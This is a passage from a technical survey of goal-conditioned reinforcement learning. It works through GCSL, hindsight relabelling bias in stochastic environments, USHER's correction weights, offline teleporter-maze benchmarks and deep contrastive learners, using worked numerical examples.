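The drawback of GCSL is its weaker notion of success. It trains the agent to be at the goal when time runs out, without favouring short routes. Suppose an agent starts in cell 36, moves up to 24, up again to 12, back down to 24 and then right to 25. When this attempt is relabelled with goal 25, it contains two different actions in cell 24, up and right, that both eventually led to the goal. A network that doesn't receive h would learn to choose each of them half the time. Q-learning on the same attempt, with the values from the earlier example, gives 0 for moving right and −1.9 for moving up, so it would always choose right. In their experiments, however, Ghosh and colleagues found that the routes GCSL learned were fairly direct.

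They also proved that perfect imitation yields the best possible policy when actions have predictable outcomes and the recorded attempts include every action in every situation. A second theorem, for environments with random outcomes, gives a lower bound on the chance of success, but the bound subtracts a penalty of 4T(T − 1)α², where T is the episode length and α measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. With 50 steps, the penalty exceeds 1, the largest value a probability can take, once α passes about 0.01. The bound is therefore of little use unless the policy changes very slowly.

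Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks, including moving through rooms, pushing an object, opening a door and turning an object with a robotic hand. GCSL matched or beat HER (with TD3, an improved version of DDPG) and PPO, a widely used on-policy method, on all but the door task, where PPO was slightly better. Its final results also varied less than those of HER across nine combinations of network size and update frequency. Its main weakness was exploration, since the agent found new behaviour mostly through randomness in its own actions.

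### When copying makes a policy worse

Imitating one's own attempts does not always lead to improvement. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, showed that each round of the method amounts to two operations. The first averages the agent's behaviour over all the goals it was pursuing, because relabelling discards the information about which goal prompted which action. The second shifts the average towards actions that tend to reach the goal in question:

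new probability of a for goal g ∝ average probability of a × chance that a leads to g

The second operation improves on the average policy, but the averaging may already have thrown away more than it regains.

Training an agent to imitate its relabelled attempts can make an optimal policy worse. In an invented example with one decision and two goals, A and B, moving left reaches A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and moving right does the reverse. The agent already follows the best policy, going left for A and right for B, and succeeds 60% of the time. Averaged over both goals, it goes left half the time. Among the attempts that ended at A, 60% began with a move to the left, so the imitating agent learns to go left for A only 60% of the time. After one round of training, its success rate falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, a relative drop of 13%.

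The original study's counterexample, which has continuous actions, also loses about 13%. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that in some environments, repeated rounds keep making the policy worse. A larger network or more data cannot help, because the problem is what the agent is copying. The risk is greatest when different goals require different actions in the same states. Averaging does no harm if the attempts at different goals never overlap, and it can help by smoothing out noise if all the goals need similar actions.

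The necessary information is still in the data. In the example, dividing the imitated probabilities (0.6 and 0.4) by how often the agent took each action overall (0.5 and 0.5) gives 1.2 and 0.8. These have the same ratio as the true chances of reaching A, so an agent could tell that left is better. Eysenbach and colleagues worked with the learned probabilities more carefully to derive a modified method that is guaranteed to improve the policy under some assumptions.

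### Learning from the missed goal

GCSL also discards the fact that an attempt failed. If an agent is biased towards moving right, all its attempts end on the right, relabelling turns them into successes for goals on the right, and copying them strengthens the bias. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) briefly trained a policy to move right whatever its goal, then let it practise on goals spread over a flat area. GCSL never overcame the bias. Their method, GCSL with negative feedback, almost reached the performance of an agent that had started without it.

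The method evaluates each attempt against both a relabelled goal and the original one. Its network estimates the probability that taking a given action in a given state will lead to a given goal. For the relabelled goal, training pushes the estimate for the recorded action towards 1. For the original goal, it pushes the estimate towards a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the final state came to that goal. A near miss therefore counts as a partial success, while an attempt that ended far from the goal counts against the actions that led there.

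Writing this closeness score as a formula would bring back the earlier difficulties with distance. Zhang and colleagues instead train a second network to estimate it from the agent's own records. In the training examples, two states count as close if the agent visited them within five steps of each other in the same attempt, and as distant if they were farther apart or came from different attempts. Two points on either side of a wall can then be scored as far apart even if their coordinates are similar.

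The table gives the final distance from the goal in some of the tests, averaged over five training runs. Smaller distances are better.

| Task | With negative feedback | GCSL | HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 0.085 | 0.187 | 0.066 |
| Area with an obstacle | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.299 |
| Four connected rooms | 0.495 | 0.781 | 0.658 |
| Pushing a puck (puck's distance) | 0.078 | 0.306 | 0.463 |

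The gain over GCSL is clear throughout, but the comparison with HER is less informative. In these tasks, the HER agents used DQN with a reward equal to the negative straight-line distance from the goal, which resembles the shaped rewards that failed in the 2017 experiments. They also took a random action only once in a thousand steps. HER might have done better with a plain success signal and more exploration.

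A separate test on the area with an obstacle supports the explanation for the gain over GCSL. An agent that learned only from relabelled goals got stuck, one that learned only from its original goals improved slowly, and one that used both did best. The relabelled goals contributed most of the training signal at first, and the original goals contributed more as the agent improved.

Negative feedback can also penalize correct actions. In the Cliff Walking attempt, all three moves lie on a shortest safe route to cell 47, and the agent missed it only because time ran out. Cell 26 is ten moves from cell 47, so a well-trained closeness network would give the pair a score near 0. Training would then lower the estimates for all three moves, especially the last, because the method gives more weight to steps near the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the signal does not identify why an attempt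 failed. An unreachable goal has the same effect, so a wrapper that offers ten cliff cells as goals would also cause correct moves to be penalized.

The same mechanism can also teach an agent what to avoid. In another test, the researchers marked a circular danger zone and set the target to 0 for any action that would enter it. Almost all versions of the trained agent still reached their goals and avoided the centre of the zone after the researchers switched off every safeguard. The method doesn't guarantee avoidance, and someone has to mark the danger zone.

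### Combining imitation with a Q-function

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GCHR* that relabelling alone leaves much of the recorded experience unused. Their hybrid method keeps HER's Q-function and uses imitation to guide the policy. It still trains the policy to choose actions with high Q-values, but adds two terms to the objective. The first, the imitation term from GCSL, trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action when given a relabelled goal.

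The second term is new and applies to the commanded goal. It averages the actions that a slightly older copy of the policy would choose for goals the agent reached during an attempt. Training then pulls the policy for the commanded goal towards this average. On the Cliff Walking grid, an agent that has learned from the attempt above would move up from cell 36 for any of the goals 24, 25 and 26. The average is therefore also "up", and training pulls the policy for cell 47 towards that action, although the agent has never reached cell 47 and imitation alone would provide no training signal for it.

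The suggestion is useful when the places the agent has visited are on the way to its target, but they may not be. If an attempt in Frozen Lake ended in a hole, the hole is one of the goals it reached, so the average will include moves towards the hole. The Q-function then has to outweigh these moves.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms and hands, using SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) as the learning algorithm. SAC plus HER is the fairest comparison because it lacks only the two extra terms.

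| Task | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Arm: push a box | 9.4% | 60.5% |
| Arm: pick up and place a box | 10.8% | 35.4% |
| Hand: reach a pose | 17.6% | 75.5% |

These figures probably reflect faster learning more than a higher final success rate. In 2017, HER alone solved a very similar pushing task almost perfectly, and GCHR reached 99.5% on pushing after training in a separate test by Lei and colleagues. When they measured learning speed directly, GCHR's advantage was smaller. It needed about 4,000 training samples to reach a 45% success rate on pushing, while DDPG with HER needed more than 6,000, so GCHR was roughly 1.5 times as efficient.

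When the researchers removed one term at a time, removing the new term hurt performance more than removing imitation. GCHR also held up best when they added random noise to the arm's actions, while methods based only on imitation got much worse. This is consistent with GCSL's strongest guarantee, which assumes predictable outcomes. On the hardest hand tasks, which involve rotating a block about several axes, GCHR's success rates were lower and varied more between runs.

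## Why relabelling underrates risk when outcomes are random

In a stochastic environment, where the same action in the same state can have different outcomes, relabelling makes risky actions look better than they are. HER relabels an attempt only with goals that the attempt reached. When an accident keeps the agent from a goal, HER relabels that attempt with a different goal, so the data for the missed goal undercount such accidents. Researchers call this survivorship error hindsight bias, after the human habit of overrating how predictable an outcome was once it is known. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados et al., 2022) compares the resulting behaviour to running red lights.

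### A shortcut that usually fails

Suppose an agent has two ways to reach its goal. A shortcut gets there in one step with probability 0.25 and otherwise stops the agent for good. A safe route always takes six steps. With a signal of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the shortcut has a value of 0.25 and the safe route has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the agent should take the safe route.

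Suppose the agent tries the shortcut 100 times with this commanded goal and succeeds 25 times. HER stores each try once with the commanded goal and four times with the state it led to.

| Outcome | Tries | Records with the commanded goal | Relabelled records with the same goal | Relabelled records with another goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 25 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| Stopped for good | 75 | 75 | 0 | 300 |

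Of the 200 records with the true goal, 125 show success. Q-learning averages over these records, so it assigns the shortcut a value of 125/200 = 0.625. The safe route keeps its value of 0.59 because every record of it shows the same outcome. The shortcut now ranks above the safe route, so the agent takes it and succeeds a quarter of the time instead of every time.

More data would not help, since 1,000 tries would produce 2,000 records with 1,250 successes. What matters is the number of relabelled copies, k. If the true chance of success is p, the estimate is

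p(1 + k) / (1 + pk)

For the shortcut, this gives 0.25 with no relabelling, 0.57 when k is 3, 0.625 when k is 4 and 0.75 when k is 8. The ranking therefore flips at k = 4, and the 2017 robot-arm experiments worked best with k set to 4 or 8. Actions that rarely succeed gain the most in relative terms. With k at 4, an action that works 1% of the time looks almost five times as good as it is, while one that works 90% of the time looks only 9% better.

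None of the 500 records is false, which makes the error easy to miss. The commanded goal doesn't affect how the environment responds, and this would justify relabelling if the substitute goal were independent of the outcome. But HER picks the substitute goal after the outcome, so that goal carries information about what happened. Among the records relabelled with the true goal, the shortcut always works. Schramm and colleagues argue that the derivation of an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, wrongly assumed that the next state was independent of the goal.

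Imitating relabelled attempts handles the shortcut differently. If the agent tries each route 100 times and stops whenever it reaches the goal, the successful attempts are 25 shortcuts and 100 safe trips. A policy that copies them takes the shortcut less often because failed shortcuts leave fewer examples to copy, but it still takes this bad route 20% of the time.

### When the error appears and when it doesn't

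Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved two theorems about this error. In one, they take any environment with a finite number of states and add an action that sends the agent to a uniformly random state and freezes it there. If HER's learned values converge, they overestimate this action for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move. The proof assumes that exploration gives every action a nonzero probability and can reach every state, whatever the commanded goal.

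A frozen agent stays where it landed. When HER relabels the jump with a later state, that state is always the landing place, so the jump always appears to have worked. Suppose there are 48 states, the agent jumps 4,800 times, and its commanded goals are spread evenly. About 100 of the jumps have a given state as their commanded goal, and about 2 of those land on it. Across all 4,800 jumps, about 100 land on that state, and with k at 4, HER adds 400 relabelled records for them, all successes. The records for that goal then show 402 successes in 500, or 80%, for an action that works about 2% of the time.

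Blier and Ollivier tested this in a four-dimensional space where an agent that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side. The agent moved in small, noisy steps. Once the freeze action was available, HER failed to learn, although the same kind of learner without relabelling succeeded. Schramm and colleagues later ran a version of the test and found that HER learned to take the freeze action every time.

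The other theorem concerns deterministic environments, in which a state and an action determine the next state. If every target state is also reachable from every starting state, HER is an unbiased form of Q-learning. Its average update points towards the correct target. The true Q-function is a fixed point, meaning the average update leaves it unchanged, and it is the only one if the number of states is finite.

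In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so the goal adds no information about it. Relabelling changes how often each combination of state, action and goal appears in training, but not which state follows. The reachability condition and exploration that can choose any action together ensure that every combination appears.

This result helps explain HER's success on simulated robot arms, which respond predictably. It does not guarantee that a neural network will converge, or that it will do so at any particular speed. Cliff Walking's standard moves are also deterministic, but its cliff goals are unreachable, which violates the theorem's other condition. The theorem does not apply to Frozen Lake with slippery ice, because a move can carry the agent sideways. Some later research avoids the problem by using only deterministic environments. Wu and Chen (2023)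 do this in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* to keep hindsight bias out of their results while they study a separate error, which arises when a learner adds up rewards over several recorded steps.

### Correcting the records with weights

An early remedy addressed a different source of bias. In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) argued that HER is biased because an agent pursuing the substitute goal would probably not have chosen the recorded action. They made rewards larger on relabelled steps than on original ones, which sped up learning in two simulated robot-arm tasks. This would not stop the agent from preferring the shortcut, because doubling the signal on relabelled records would multiply the apparent values of both routes by 1.8, leaving the shortcut's value higher.

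USHER, the method of Schramm and colleagues, keeps the relabelled records but weights them differently. It first splits the goal in two. The agent acts on the policy goal, g_π, which stays as it was during the attempt. The reward goal, g_r, defines success, and only this goal is replaced in hindsight. The value function becomes Q(s, a, g_r, g_π), the expected return for reaching g_r while acting as if the goal were g_π. When the agent chooses an action, the two goals are the same.

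Holding the policy goal fixed makes it possible to predict where the agent will go next, and therefore which goals relabelling is likely to pick. USHER compares that prediction before and after the outcome of an action:

W = f(g_r | s, a) / [ α · f(g_r | s, a) + (1 − α) · f(g_r | s′) ]

Here f(g_r | s, a) is the chance that relabelling would pick g_r, judged before the outcome is known, and f(g_r | s′) is the same chance once the agent has reached s′. Both also depend on the policy goal and the number of steps left. A fraction α of reward goals is drawn without regard to the outcome. A record's weight is below 1 if the outcome made the goal more likely to be picked, and above 1 if it made the goal less likely.

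In the shortcut example, half of the 200 records carry the true goal because it was commanded and the other half because the attempt reached it, so α is 0.5. The chance of reaching the goal is 0.25 before the outcome, 1 after a success and 0 after a stop.

| Outcome | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 125 | 0.25 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 0.4 | 50 |
| Stopped for good | 75 | 0.25 / 0.125 = 2 | 150 |

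The weighted success rate is 50/200 = 0.25, which is correct. The example also shows why α cannot be 0. Relabelling never attaches the true goal to a failed shortcut, so there are no records of those failures to weight. USHER therefore draws some reward goals uniformly from all possible goals.

In practice nobody knows these chances, so a network has to estimate them, and a poor estimate can produce an extreme weight. Schramm and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c, and got the best performance with c at about 0.3. In the example, this limit would change the weights from 0.4 and 2 to 0.77 and 1.3, and the shortcut would appear to be worth about 0.50. This is still double its true value but below 0.59, so the agent would take the safe route. A looser limit brings the estimate closer to the truth but makes learning noisier.

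### How well the weights work

Schramm and colleagues began with a small grid much like the shortcut example, in which one square on the direct path had a 75% chance of stopping the robot. HER overestimated the value of the direct path and took it. USHER and ordinary Q-learning learned correct values and took the longer path.

In another test, a simulated car had to get past a traffic light that started on a random colour and stayed green for one second, yellow for one and red for four. The car trained with HER ran the red light, while the one trained with USHER waited and succeeded more often.

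A simulated robot on a mobile base had to throw a ball to a random target, with a 50% chance of wind that could blow the ball off course. HER and USHER improved at the same pace until HER began to do worse. USHER went on to reach a 75% success rate, compared with 55% for HER.

The researchers also trained a wheeled robot to drive around obstacles when its shorter route might be blocked. In simulation, the HER version kept driving into the obstacle and succeeded about half the time, while the USHER version hit it once, turned to go around and succeeded nearly every time. On a physical robot, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4 of 10. The simulated results are much better evidence for the method, because a difference of two goals in ten could easily be chance and the physical robot only replayed action sequences recorded in simulation, without reacting to what happened.

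On three deterministic robot-arm tasks, USHER matched HER, so the correction does not seem to slow learning where it isn't needed. It needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, but this mattered little in these experiments because simulation took most of the time.

USHER's guarantee depends on the Markov assumption that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. The throwing task breaks this assumption because the simulator set a constant wind at the start of each attempt, so earlier steps contained information about the wind that the current state did not. USHER still beat HER there, but it underestimated its own returns. The same limitation applies to any converted environment whose observations omit part of the state, such as a game seen one frame at a time. The standard Stable-Baselines3 replay buffer does not include USHER's correction,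 so a user who wraps a stochastic environment gets plain HER with its bias.

### Learning without hindsight goals

The simplest way to avoid the bias is to keep only the commanded goals, but then the agent rarely sees a success. Blier and Ollivier found that a learner of this kind stopped working when they raised the number of dimensions in their test space from four to six. Their alternative, δ-DQN, uses the fact that every state satisfies some goal, so the learner can credit that goal directly without waiting for a lucky match. After an action a takes the agent from s to s′, the table version makes two updates:

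q(s, a, goal of s) ← q(s, a, goal of s) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η [ γ · max q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g) ]

The goal g in the lower line is drawn at random, independently of the attempt. The method therefore counts accidents in full and is unbiased even when outcomes are random. When all goals are equally likely, q is the ordinary Q-value multiplied by the number of goals, so each goal's ranking of actions stays the same.

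The drawback is high variance, meaning that individual updates scatter widely around their correct average. Suppose there are 48 goals, the learning rate η is 0.01, and the agent leaves s and never returns. The entry for the goal at s should settle at 48. It rises by 0.01 on every visit and falls by about 0.48 on the one visit in 48 when the random draw picks that goal. Information about a goal also spreads slowly to other states, since it moves back a step only when the draw picks that goal.

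This is a serious handicap in larger problems. δ-DQN learned in the space with the freeze action, where HER failed, and it always did better than the learner that kept only commanded goals. But it failed in versions of the space with more than 15 dimensions, which HER could still handle, and it learned nothing on a simulated box-pushing task that HER solves easily. Poor exploration doesn't explain the box-pushing failure, since the arm often pushed the box by chance. Blier and Ollivier also cite the fact that the network has to represent very large values near a goal and very small ones everywhere else.

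Schramm and colleagues saw a related problem when they used the same technique to predict future goals. The estimates grew without limit until a random goal was close enough, then fell sharply back towards zero. USHER draws some goals from the attempt itself to keep the increases and decreases balanced, then uses the weights to remove the bias this introduces.

### Recent work on lucky outcomes

Much of the newer research is on offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot test a risky route itself. These methods also train the agent on goals taken from later in the same recording, so it can mistake a route that succeeded by luck for a reliable one.

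*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes handling randomness correctly as an open problem and includes a maze to test it. The maze has teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. A simulated four-legged robot trained with HIQL, a method that breaks long routes into subgoals, reached 91% of its goals in an ordinary maze of the same size and 42% in the maze with teleporters. QRL, which assumes deterministic moves, was tested with a simple moving point, and its success rate fell from 86% in the ordinary maze to 4% with teleporters. Relabelling only partly explains such drops, because some of these methods also train their value estimates to lean towards the better outcomes in the data, which favours luck as well as good decisions.

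*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a planner that beat HIQL in two ordinary mazes when both learned from aimless wandering, scoring 60.4% to HIQL's 32.4% in the smaller one. In the teleporter maze, however, it scored 21.4% to HIQL's 26.8%. The paper attributes this result to transitions that no action can control, and notes that relabelling with future states can include favourable outcomes the agent cannot choose. Replanning helps little because it can begin only after the teleporter has moved the agent to an exit.

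A month later, *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reported a large improvement. Its method, Branch-aware Graph Planning, trains a network to predict the next five steps, places landmarks where the prediction is most uncertain, such as the entrance to a teleporter, and plans a route between them. Before sending the agent to a landmark, the planner checks everywhere the recorded attempts went after reaching it. If one of those places has no known route to the goal, the planner rules the landmark out or heavily penalises it. The network that controls the robot trains on short stretches of the recordings, so errors have less distance to build up.

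The table gives success rates for the four-legged robot in the teleporter maze with three kinds of recorded data.

| Recorded data | Best of seven earlier methods | Branch-aware planning |
|---|---|---|
| Long trips to random goals | 53% | 90% |
| Short trips that the agent has to join up | 39% | 92% |
| Aimless wandering | 53% | 93% |

Most of the gain comes from checking what happens after a landmark. When Bae and colleagues replaced that check with an ordinary estimate of the distance between landmarks, average success on the first two kinds of data fell from 91% to 44%. The method also continued to perform well as they increased the number of teleporter entrances from zero to four, while HIQL got steadily worse on the long trips.

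Branch-aware planning gets these results through caution, without estimating the true odds. Suppose the shortcut from the earlier example failed only once in 100 tries. Its value would be 0.99, well above the safe route's 0.59, but a single recorded dead end would still rule it out under the planner's cost formula. The planner can also underrate risk, because it cannot avoid an accident that never appears in the recordings. Because it works offline, its results don't show how well an agent that gathers its own experience through a wrapper would do.

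A related error affects contrastive learning, which learns from the states that follow an action. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines tasks in which a failure ends the attempt. Training then draws its examples only from the states before the failure and treats them as the agent's whole future. Suppose an action leads to failure after three more states, and the discount factor is 0.9. Those three states make up 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the discounted future the agent would have had by surviving. Treating them as 100% inflates the action's apparent chance of reaching each of them by a factor of 3.7.

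## Learning to reach goals without calculating a reward

HER needs a signal for every step, while GCSL needs none but copies past actions without working out which are best. Contrastive reinforcement learning compares actions without a reward. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a network to recognise which states tend to follow an action, and prove that its output ranks actions by their chance of leading to a goal.

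### Picking out the state that followed

Each training example starts with a stored state s and action a. The learner samples the true future state from a random number of steps later in the same attempt. With γ = 0.9, that state is one step ahead with probability 0.1, two steps with probability 0.09, three with 0.081 and so on, so near futures come up more often than distant ones. The learner then has to pick out the true future state from a set that includes decoys, which are future states taken from other examples.

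Two networks do the work. One turns the state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and the other turns a candidate state g into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The score of a candidate is the dot product φ(s, a) · ψ(g), which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A standard loss called InfoNCE compares the scores:

loss = −log [ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(g₁)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(gⱼ)) ]

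Here g₁ is the true future state, and the sum runs over all N candidates, including g₁. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to g₁, so the loss approaches 0 as this probability approaches 1.

Suppose the agent moved right from cell 24 of the Cliff Walking grid and later stood in cell 26. The decoys are cells 12 and 3, and φ(24, right) is currently (1, 2). All the numbers are invented.

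| Candidate | ψ(g) | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (followed) | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| 12 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

The loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. The last column shows how strongly training pushes each score up or down. The push up on the right answer's score equals one minus its probability, and the push down on each decoy's score equals that decoy's probability. If the scores moved by these amounts, the probability of the right answer would rise to 0.77. Cell 12 may be the true future state in another example, which would push its score back up. Over many examples, the score settles where the upward and downward pushes balance.

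### Why the score ranks actions

Let p(g | s, a) be the chance that a future state drawn in this way is g, and let p(g) be how often g appears among all the future states drawn. Eysenbach and colleagues show that p(g | s, a) is a Q-value, the return of an agent that receives a reward of 1 − γ for every step it spends at g. An agent that reaches g in three moves and stays there has a value of 0.81 at γ = 0.9, the same as under the 1-and-0 signal. The researchers use this reward only in the proof, and the learner never calculates it.

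The balance point follows from asking how likely each candidate is to be the true one. If it is candidate j, then gⱼ came from p(g | s, a) and all the others came from p(g). The chance of that is

p(gⱼ | s, a) × (product of p(gᵢ) over the other candidates) = [ p(gⱼ | s, a) / p(gⱼ) ] × (product of p(gᵢ) over all candidates)

The product on the right is the same for every j, so it cancels when the learner compares candidates. The network's probabilities are proportional to exp(score), and they are correct when

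score = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ] = log Q(s, a, g) − log p(g)

The agent chooses an action by comparing scores for a single goal. Since p(g) is the same for every action, it does not affect the choice. Suppose the agent is in cell 24 and the goal is cell 26, which makes up 2% of all future states. Moving right leads to the goal with a discounted probability of 0.20, and moving up with 0.05. Their scores are log(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 and log(0.05/0.02) = 0.92. If cell 26 were five times as common, the scores would be 0.69 and −0.69, and the score for moving right would still be 1.39 higher.

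The InfoNCE version can rank actions wrongly because each comparison involves several candidates but only one action. Adding 2 to every score for moving up would leave the loss unchanged, but moving up would then score 2.92 for cell 26 and beat moving right. Adding a small penalty, the square of log Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a) · ψ(gⱼ)), pulls the overall level of the scores towards the same value for every action. The main version in the 2022 study avoids the problem because its network classifies each candidate separately as true or false, so adding a constant to an action's scores would change the loss.

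An agent with four possible moves can compare their scores directly. For a robot arm with continuous movements, another network, the policy, learns to output actions that score highly. This procedure doesn't build targets from the learner's own estimates, which removes one of the three conditions that together can make Q-values grow without limit. It also doesn't require a frozen copy of the network.

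The method also avoids the survivorship error that makes HER prefer a shortcut that works only a quarter of the time, provided that the recordings continue after the agent arrives or stops. A quarter of the shortcut's future states are then the goal, which gives the correct value of 0.25. Recordings that end when the agent fails inflate the estimates, as *Arrive and Survive* describes.

A subtler problem is that the stored attempts pursued many different goals. The score therefore estimates the chance of reaching g if the agent acts as it did on average, which can underrate an action that helps only if the agent keeps heading for g. GCSL averages in the same way, but the averaging hurts contrastive learning less because it picks the highest-scoring action instead of copying the mixture. In the two-goal example where imitation cut an optimal policy's success from 60% to 52%, the scores for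 goal A are log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for left and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for right, so the agent always goes left and still succeeds 60% of the time.

For longer tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a round of training approximately improves the policy. The proof requires the learner to discard examples whose actions would have been much more or less likely under the goal reached than under the goal commanded. The guarantee allows an error of up to 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the mismatch the filter permits. At γ = 0.99 this is 198ε, and the policy's value cannot exceed 1, so the filter would have to be extremely strict for the guarantee to be useful. In experiments the filter could lower performance, and the researchers left it out.

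### What the method still assumes

Someone still has to define the goals and the rule for determining which goal the agent has achieved from the full state. The standard experiments also assume that the agent observes the full state and draws its practice goals from a known distribution.

The experiments still need a success threshold, but only to score the finished agent. In the 2022 experiments it was 5 cm for the robot-arm tasks and 0.5 m for a four-legged robot in a maze. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) had the agent pursue one fixed goal throughout training. They gave the resulting success signal to some of the competing methods but not to the contrastive learner. A wrapper that ends each episode when the agent succeeds, like the one by Åström and colleagues, would still need a success test during training. Much of the work below avoids this by letting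 every episode run for 1,000 steps.

The original experiments covered simulated robot arms and mazes. The hardest task that used direct measurements of the state was moving an object from one bin to another, and only the contrastive learner solved it. When the agent saw only images, the contrastive learner's success rate stayed below 50% on that task and on a pushing task, while HER and the other methods made no progress. A method that modelled future states directly did better than the contrastive learner in the four-legged robot's maze, where the goal was two coordinates. On another image-based pushing task, changing the object's colour barely affected the contrastive learner's success rate, but changing the table's colour reduced it from 78% to 0%.

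### From 4 layers to 1,024

Reinforcement learning normally uses networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues made the contrastive learner's networks far deeper in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025). They used JaxGCRL, which Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues had presented in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (2024). JaxGCRL is a set of tasks and code that runs many simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. With it, an experiment of 10 million steps takes about ten minutes, up to 22 times faster than with the 2022 code.

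This line of work replaces the dot product with a score based on distance:

score = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

The score rises as the two lists of numbers get closer. Wang and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula, as does the main text of Bortkiewicz and colleagues. Without it, a goal would score higher the farther it lay from the action. The appendix to the benchmark paper includes the minus sign, and so do Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), who use the same code, in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

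Simply stacking layers tends to make training unstable. Wang and colleagues grouped the layers into blocks of four, and each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. They also rescaled the values inside each layer and used Swish, a smooth activation function. Removing the rescaling or replacing Swish with the more common ReLU made the deep networks perform much worse. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal in six of the ten tasks.

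| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: push an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Arm: move an object between bins | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Four-legged robot: Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Four-legged robot: U4-Maze | 11 | 286 | 25× |
| Humanoid: open ground | 13 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid: U-Maze | 3 | 159 | 50× |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2 to 50 times. The largest ratio was 1,051, in a big humanoid maze, but it mostly reflects a starting point near zero, since performance rose from 0.06 steps to 59. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. The jump came at 8 layers in the four-legged robot's Big Maze and at 64 in the humanoid's U-Maze, where performance rose again at 256 and 1,024. The policy's training broke down at the start with 1,024 layers, so the researchers kept the policy at 512 and used 1,024 only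 for the two scoring networks.

The deeper agents also moved differently, although the goal was only a position and nothing in training specified how to reach it. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, while with 16 it walked there upright. In the U-Maze, where a wall stands between the start and the goal, a 64-layer humanoid struggled and collapsed. At 256 layers, some agents folded forward and vaulted the wall, and others sat on it and wriggled across.

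The deep contrastive learner outperformed every alternative on 8 of the 10 tasks. The alternatives included GCSL and two learners with hindsight relabelling (SAC with HER and TD3 with HER). On the other two tasks, both humanoid mazes, plain SAC learned faster early on and the deep learner only caught up with it. The alternatives used standard-sized networks, but SAC and TD3 did not benefit from extra depth when the researchers tried it. Deeper networks take longer to train, however. Training a 64-layer network to control the humanoid on open ground took 11 hours, compared with half an hour for SAC, and the 1,024-layer run in the U-Maze took 134 hours.

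Part of the improvement comes from what the deep network can represent, and part from the experience it gathers. To separate them, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, all collected by one agent. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, so a deep network could not make up for poor exploration. Similarly, depth brought little benefit in most tests on fixed datasets, where the learner cannot gather new experience.

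In the U4-Maze, the 4-layer network gave high scores to places near the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer network's scores followed the corridor. But the policy still receives the goal as raw coordinates, which point through the wall. Swaminathan and colleagues give it the direction and distance to the goal in the space that the scoring network has learned. They also have the agent practise on places it has already visited. With networks of the usual depth, the combination beat the ordinary contrastive learner on seven of nine tasks, raising success on an easy pushing task from 4% to 55%. It did worse when a four-legged robot had to move a ball, succeeding 13% of the time compared with 23%. Collecting data with the final goal as the target raised the success rate to 21%, so the choice of practice targets caused most of the loss.

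### Reaching the goal and staying there

In theory, the contrastive score favours staying at the goal, because Q counts every step spent there. But Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw the humanoid throw itself at the target and fall as soon as it arrived. Even with larger networks and more data, the best agent spent less than half of each episode at the goal on seven tasks. The researchers suspect that training does not optimise the policy's objective well.

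Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, published in May, replace the contrastive task with a prediction of when the agent will arrive. They borrow from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until an event such as a death or a machine failure. For each future step t, a network estimates the hazard h(t), the chance that the agent arrives at that step given that it has not arrived before. Multiplying the chances of not arriving gives S(t), the probability that the agent is still on its way after step t, and the value of an action is its discounted waiting time with a minus sign:

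Q = −[ S(0) + γS(1) + γ²S(2) + … ]

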